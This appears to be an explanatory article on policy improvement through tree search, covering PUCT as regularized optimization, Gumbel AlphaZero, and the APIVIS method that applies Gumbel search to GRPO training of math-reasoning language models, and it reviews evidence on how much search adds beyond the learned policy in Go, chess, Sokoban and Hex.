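A policy counts as improved at a single position if its average action value there is at least as high as before. If the values are exact for the current policy, improving it at every position also improves the policy as a whole, by the same argument as the policy improvement theorem. One simple way to improve the policy is to multiply each action's probability by a factor that rises with the action's value, then rescale the probabilities so they sum to one. This moves probability from worse actions to better ones, so the average value can't fall.

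With estimated values, only the average estimate is certain to rise. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, therefore give uncertain estimates less influence. They multiply each action's estimated advantage by

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is the variance they expect among the true advantages. If the two are equal, the estimated advantage counts for half. The change improved overall performance in tests that included 9 × 9 Go and chess. But the formula assumes that errors average out to zero, so it offers no protection against a value network that consistently misjudges a type of position, as KataGo does with rings of stones.

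AlphaZero doesn't use such a formula directly. Its designers chose the PUCT rule because it worked. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that the rule's visit shares approximate the policy y that maximises

(average of Q under y) − λ · KL(π ‖ y), with λ = c√N / (|A| + N)

where π is the policy before the search, N the number of simulations and |A| the number of actions. The exact solution is

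y(a) = λ · π(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. An action's probability is multiplied by λ / (α − Q(a)), which rises with its value, so with exact values this policy is guaranteed to be at least as good as the old one.

In the example, λ is 0.097 after 100 simulations, and the formula gives 0.21, 0.77 and 0.02, which match the visit shares. After 800 simulations λ is 0.035, so the old policy has much less influence.

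The approximation is poor for short searches. After five simulations, A has four visits and B has one, so the visit shares are 0.80, 0.20 and 0. B's estimated value is already much higher than A's, yet training on these shares would raise A's probability. With the same values, the exact formula gives 0.47, 0.48 and 0.05. The average value is 0.16 under the visit shares and 0.24 under the formula.

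Grill and colleagues tested the exact formula in MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the environment instead of using the rules. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, their version was far better than standard MuZero with five simulations per move, but the two performed similarly from about 24 simulations. With five simulations, most of the gain came from giving the policy a better training target. With 50, most of it came from using the formula inside the tree, where positions still get few visits.

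### Gumbel AlphaZero

Short searches can also fail because they never evaluate the best move. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three actions. The policy's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the true values are 0, 0 and 1. A program that evaluates the two most probable actions and takes the better one earns 0. Sampling from the policy would earn 0.2 on average, so the search makes play worse even though its values are exact.

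Gumbel AlphaZero's solution relies on a known sampling trick. If a program adds an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's probability, the action with the highest total is a sample from the policy, and the n actions with the highest totals are a sample of n different actions.

1. Draw a Gumbel number g(a) for every action and keep the n actions with the highest g(a) + log π(a).
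2. Evaluate those actions to get Q(a).
3. Choose the one with the highest g(a) + log π(a) + σ(Q(a)), where σ is any increasing function.

Without σ(Q), step 3 would pick the action with the highest total in step 1, which is an ordinary sample from the policy. Adding σ(Q) can change that choice only to an action with a higher value, so the result is at least as good for every draw of the random numbers, and therefore on average. In the example, two sampled actions include the good one 49% of the time, so a program that weights the values heavily averages 0.49.

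When evaluations are noisy, the program divides its simulations by sequential halving. It gives every candidate the same number of simulations, drops the worse half of the candidates and repeats with the rest. *Deep reinforcement learning uncovers processes for separating azeotropic mixtures without prior knowledge* (2023) describes a version that starts with 16 candidates and 200 simulations. Each remaining candidate gets 3 simulations in the first round, then 6, 12 and 28 in the next three.

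The training target no longer depends on visit counts. The program multiplies each action's probability by exp(σ(Q)) and rescales the results. For any action it did not evaluate, it uses the policy's average value, so the missing evaluation doesn't count against that action. Danihelka and colleagues prove that training toward this target also improves the policy when the values are exact. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls such a guarantee unusual among MCTS variants.

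On 9 × 9 Go, MuZero failed to learn when its training searches used 16 simulations or fewer, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with two. With 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero did about as well as MuZero or better on full-size Go and chess. But giving the values too much weight relative to the policy's own preferences made play worse in the Atari game Beam Rider, where the screen doesn't show everything relevant.

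### A value network inside mathematics training

In October 2026, Liu, Wu and colleagues adapted Gumbel search to language models in *Improving Math Reasoning through Value-guided Informative Search*. Their method, APIVIS, adds search to GRPO. GRPO compares each answer only with the average for the same problem, so it provides no training signal when the answers are all wrong or all right.

An action in APIVIS is a passage of reasoning that ends at a blank line or at the end of the answer. At each searched point, the policy proposes four passages, and each receives an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution. A frozen value network with 1.5 billion parameters scores the partial solutions. Sequential halving divides eight simulations among the candidates, extending the more promising ones with further passages. The program adds the winner and its best continuation to the answer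 and discards the rest. It searches at most ten passages per answer.

For each problem, the policy writes three answers normally and three with search. GRPO trains on all six together, so a searched answer that succeeds where the others fail provides a strong signal. An additional loss trains the policy to imitate searched passages whose value after the search exceeds either the value before the search or the value of the policy's direct candidate. This loss applies even when the final answer is wrong. In a check on 64 problems, all six answers were wrong on 31. GRPO would have provided no training signal on those, but the additional loss still supplied 10,209 tokens to train on.

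The value network used here is the one Wang and colleagues trained for value-guided search. It estimates a small DeepSeek model's chances of success, but the policies here are Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The estimates are therefore for a different policy from the start, and the mismatch may grow as training changes the Qwen models.

Liu, Wu and colleagues prove that choosing passages by exact values can't lower the expected success rate. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the loss is at most 2ε per searched passage. With ten searched passages and ε = 0.05, the bound is 1, which is the whole range of the reward, so it provides no useful guarantee.

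The table gives the policies' average accuracy without search on four sets of mathematics problems after 100 training steps. LATR and TS-LLM are earlier methods that use branching or tree search during training, and MCTS-alpha is a tree search with the same number of simulations as APIVIS.

| Training | 1.7B model | 4B model | GPU-hours, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.22% | 18.97% | – |
| GRPO | 25.26% | 36.82% | 51 |
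| LATR | 22.59% | 36.54% | 309 |
| TS-LLM | – | 36.15% | 321 |
| GRPO with MCTS-alpha | 25.10% | 36.29% | 146 |
| GRPO with Gumbel search | – | 39.32% | 154 |
| APIVIS | 27.79% | 40.02% | 161 |

APIVIS beat GRPO by 2.5 points on the smaller model and 3.2 on the larger, and it led on every problem set. Replacing MCTS-alpha with Gumbel search added 3.0 points, while the extra loss added only 0.7. The other search methods did no better than GRPO, although they used far more computation.

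The improvement is promising but uncertain, because each configuration was trained only once and half of the average comes from two AIME contests with 30 problems each. The largest gain over GRPO on the 4B model, 4.17 points on the 2025 contest, is 20 more correct answers out of 480 attempts.

APIVIS also used about three times as much computation as GRPO, and Liu, Wu and colleagues did not test GRPO with the same amount. A version that searched only where the policy and the value network were both uncertain scored 39.98% with 98 GPU-hours, about twice as many as GRPO used. It searched an average of 0.52 passages per searched answer, compared with 3.91 in the main version. Perhaps a few decisions matter most, but removing 87% of the search lowered the score so little that it is also harder to be sure the search produced the gain.

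Measurements taken during training show more directly that the value network helped. For the 4B model, searched answers were correct 35.1% of the time and ordinary ones 29.7%. For the 1.7B model, the figures were 23.5% and 17.2%. Searched answers did better on only 25% of the 4B model's problems; they did worse on 14% and tied on the rest.

By the end of training, the value network had little measurable benefit for the larger model. On 35 held-out problems, its ranking of candidate passages had a correlation of only 0.15 with their success, which could be due to chance, and choosing the top-ranked passage brought no gain. For the smaller model, the correlation was 0.24, and choosing the top-ranked passage brought a gain of about 4 points. The larger model may have already learned most of what it could from this network, or the network may never have ranked the larger model's passages well.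 A comparison with the start of training would help show which explanation is right.

Liu, Wu and colleagues say that a frozen network keeps training stable but can become outdated and misrank passages as the policy improves. They suggest retraining it when its rankings stop being useful. They also note that their short searches only approximate the policy in the theorem, that they did not separately test the mixture of searched and ordinary answers, and that all their tasks were single-turn mathematics problems.

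### Does the gap vanish?

In many simpler tasks, it nearly does. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick et al., 2020) tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robot control, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 9 × 9 Go. The paper scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

| Use of deep search | Median score |
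|---|---|
| None, only one-step lookahead for training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both, but no search afterwards | 90.3% |
| Both, and search afterwards | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search had therefore passed into the policy. In a separate test, using search after training improved the agents' performance by 7.4 points. Only 9 × 9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly.

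In one case from the same experiments, the value network was clearly a worse guide than the policy. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced MCTS with a breadth-first search that ignored the policy, performance fell sharply. Sokoban has five actions, so five steps of this search amount to one-step lookahead, which did much worse than the policy alone. A perfect simulator didn't help, so the problem was the value estimates. Hamrick and colleagues suspect that the value network makes larger errors after actions the policy rarely takes. MCTS suffers less because the policy keeps the search close to states like those seen in training.

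In chess, looking one move ahead and choosing the move with the best value estimate still beats the policies of AlphaZero and Leela, and full search adds much more strength. Braun tested the trained program against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on its search.

| Searches per move | Elo |
|---|---|
| None, policy only | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

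By the end of training, the policy was learning to imitate searches of about 600 visits. Interpolating between the ratings gives these searches roughly 2,800 Elo, over 1,100 points more than the policy alone. With 6.3 million parameters, the policy may be too small to reproduce their results in a single pass. The searches themselves could also be improved, since in an earlier test a 600-visit search chose the same move as a 10,000-visit search in only 72.4% of positions. Longer training brought diminishing gains, and Braun expects substantial progress to require changes such as a larger network or deeper searches during training. These ratings measure the whole search, so they do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from the value head.

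More training can replace search at a fairly steady rate. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks on the board game Hex, with boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. On the largest board, a program trained with ten times more computation could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, for example about four positions per search instead of 64. This trade-off holds until the search contains a single position, where the policy is essentially playing alone.

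Search cannot improve a policy that already plays perfectly, and Jones's best programs, using search, were on par with perfect play on every board. But the training computation needed to reach that level grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If that rate continued, an 11 × 11 board would take about 49 times as much computation as a 9 × 9 one.
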